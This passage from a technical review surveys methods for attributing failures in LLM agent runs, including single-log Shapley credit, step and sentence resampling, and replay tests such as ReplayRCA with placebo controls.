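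Inserted errors can also differ from the ones agents make naturally, so natural errors are the better test for debugging real agents. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% of the natural ones, compared with 54.5%.

### Dividing credit using a single log

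Failure attribution usually identifies one agent, but sometimes people want to know how much each agent contributed. Shapley values measure this, but computing them normally requires rerunning the task with different groups of agents. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate them from a single log in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

The method has a model trace each point that earns marks in the final answer back through the messages that supplied it. It then finds the smallest groups of agents whose messages would have been enough to supply the point, and divides the marks among the agents using the Shapley formula. If one agent finds a piece of evidence, another rewrites it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original, the finder and the writer each get half the credit and the rewriter gets none.

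On 50 medical questions answered by teams of three agents, this method used 13.7 model calls per question, compared with 95.9 for exact Shapley values. Its rank correlation with the exact values was 0.81. The correlation was 0.48 when a model simply judged each agent's contribution, using the same number of calls, and 0.57 when agents were left out one at a time, using four times as many.

This was a favourable test, because the three agents worked independently and the system combined their answers afterwards. In four more complicated workflows, Jiang and colleagues corrupted each agent's output and compared the drop in the team's score with that agent's credit. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for moderate and severe corruption and 0.61 for mild corruption.

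The method sometimes missed one of two routes when either would have been enough, as with robot A and its spare, C. Some agents also contributed little to the answer but could ruin it if they failed. A log can show whose information reached the final answer, but it's weaker evidence of how the team would have done without a particular agent.

### Resampling steps and sentences

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates the effect of a step by rerunning the agent from that point. The method keeps everything before the step, has the same model choose again, and lets the agent continue. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate to compare with the original failure.

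Resampling one step creates a difficulty because it also resamples every later decision. Suppose A greets B before step 1, then waits at steps 1 and 2, though pressing at either step would have opened the door. A has an even chance of pressing at each of those steps, and B always walks at step 3.

| Step resampled | Failure rate in the reruns | Fall from the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| A's greeting | 25% | 75 points |
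| A's wait at step 1 | 25% | 75 points |
| A's wait at step 2 | 50% | 50 points |
| B's walk at step 3 | 100% | 0 points |

The greeting looks as important as the wait at step 1 only because resampling the greeting gives A two new chances to press. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is step 2, the same step as under the inevitable-failure definition. The choice can depend on the number of reruns, since more reruns may reveal a small effect at a later step.

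Shah also offers Shapley values for failures that occur only when two mistakes combine. In a simulated example where the values should have totalled 0.91, the method gave the two responsible steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about 0. Both parts of the method have been validated only on simulated examples with known answers, not on real agents.

Resampling doesn't require the model's weights, but it does require the exact prompt, tool descriptions and message history at each step, and tools that are safe to run again. Someone who built an agent on a hosted model would normally have these, but a customer of another company's agent normally wouldn't. A tool that issues real refunds, for example, shouldn't be run 100 times to explain one refund.

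The same idea works inside a single answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut a model's written reasoning off just before a sentence, have the model continue many times, and compare the final answers with those it reaches when the sentence stays. If the model answers correctly 40% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it, the sentence made a large difference. The model often replaces the sentence with one that means the same, so they also look separately at the continuations where the meaning changed.

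Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that resampling a model's reasoning from partway through measures the same kind of effect as replaying an agent, without the need to restore an environment. It requires the full text of the reasoning and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. Some providers hide their models' reasoning, so users can resample whole messages but not individual sentences of the reasoning.

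### Has anyone rerun the task?

A judge's account may be fluent and specific but wrong, so it matters whether anyone has tested it. *DoVer* (2025) describes a direct test, which is to edit a message to correct the suspected cause and then replay the task from that step. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that in such checks on four benchmarks, 68% to 84% of the steps it flagged had at least one proposed correction that turned the failure into a success.

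But an agent may succeed on a second attempt even if the diagnosis was wrong. Canale and Soulis control for this in ReplayRCA. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. They restore the environment to that step, make the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also run five continuations with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract the placebo success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

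Replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, so results need to be compared with this placebo. Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo on 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably.

In one run, an agent handling a late delivery sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Most of the models proposed a better email, and seven of these emails succeeded in all five reruns, while the placebo succeeded in one. Another model proposed changing a refund just one step earlier, at step 42. That change made things worse, failing in all five reruns while the placebo succeeded in three.

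Agreement with other judges was not a good substitute for rerunning. GPT-6 Astra chose the other models' most popular step for 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Across the 13 models, the rankings for agreement and repair had a correlation of 0.43.

A rerun is informative only if it restores the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored several copies of each from the same random seed. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position fixed the problem. The final scores were the same throughout, so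 comparing scores alone would have missed it. Anyone using reruns should first replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original step by step.

Even a faithful rerun can't show which definition to use. If A waited at both steps, pressing at either step 1 or step 2 would open the door, so ReplayRCA would give both diagnoses the full score.
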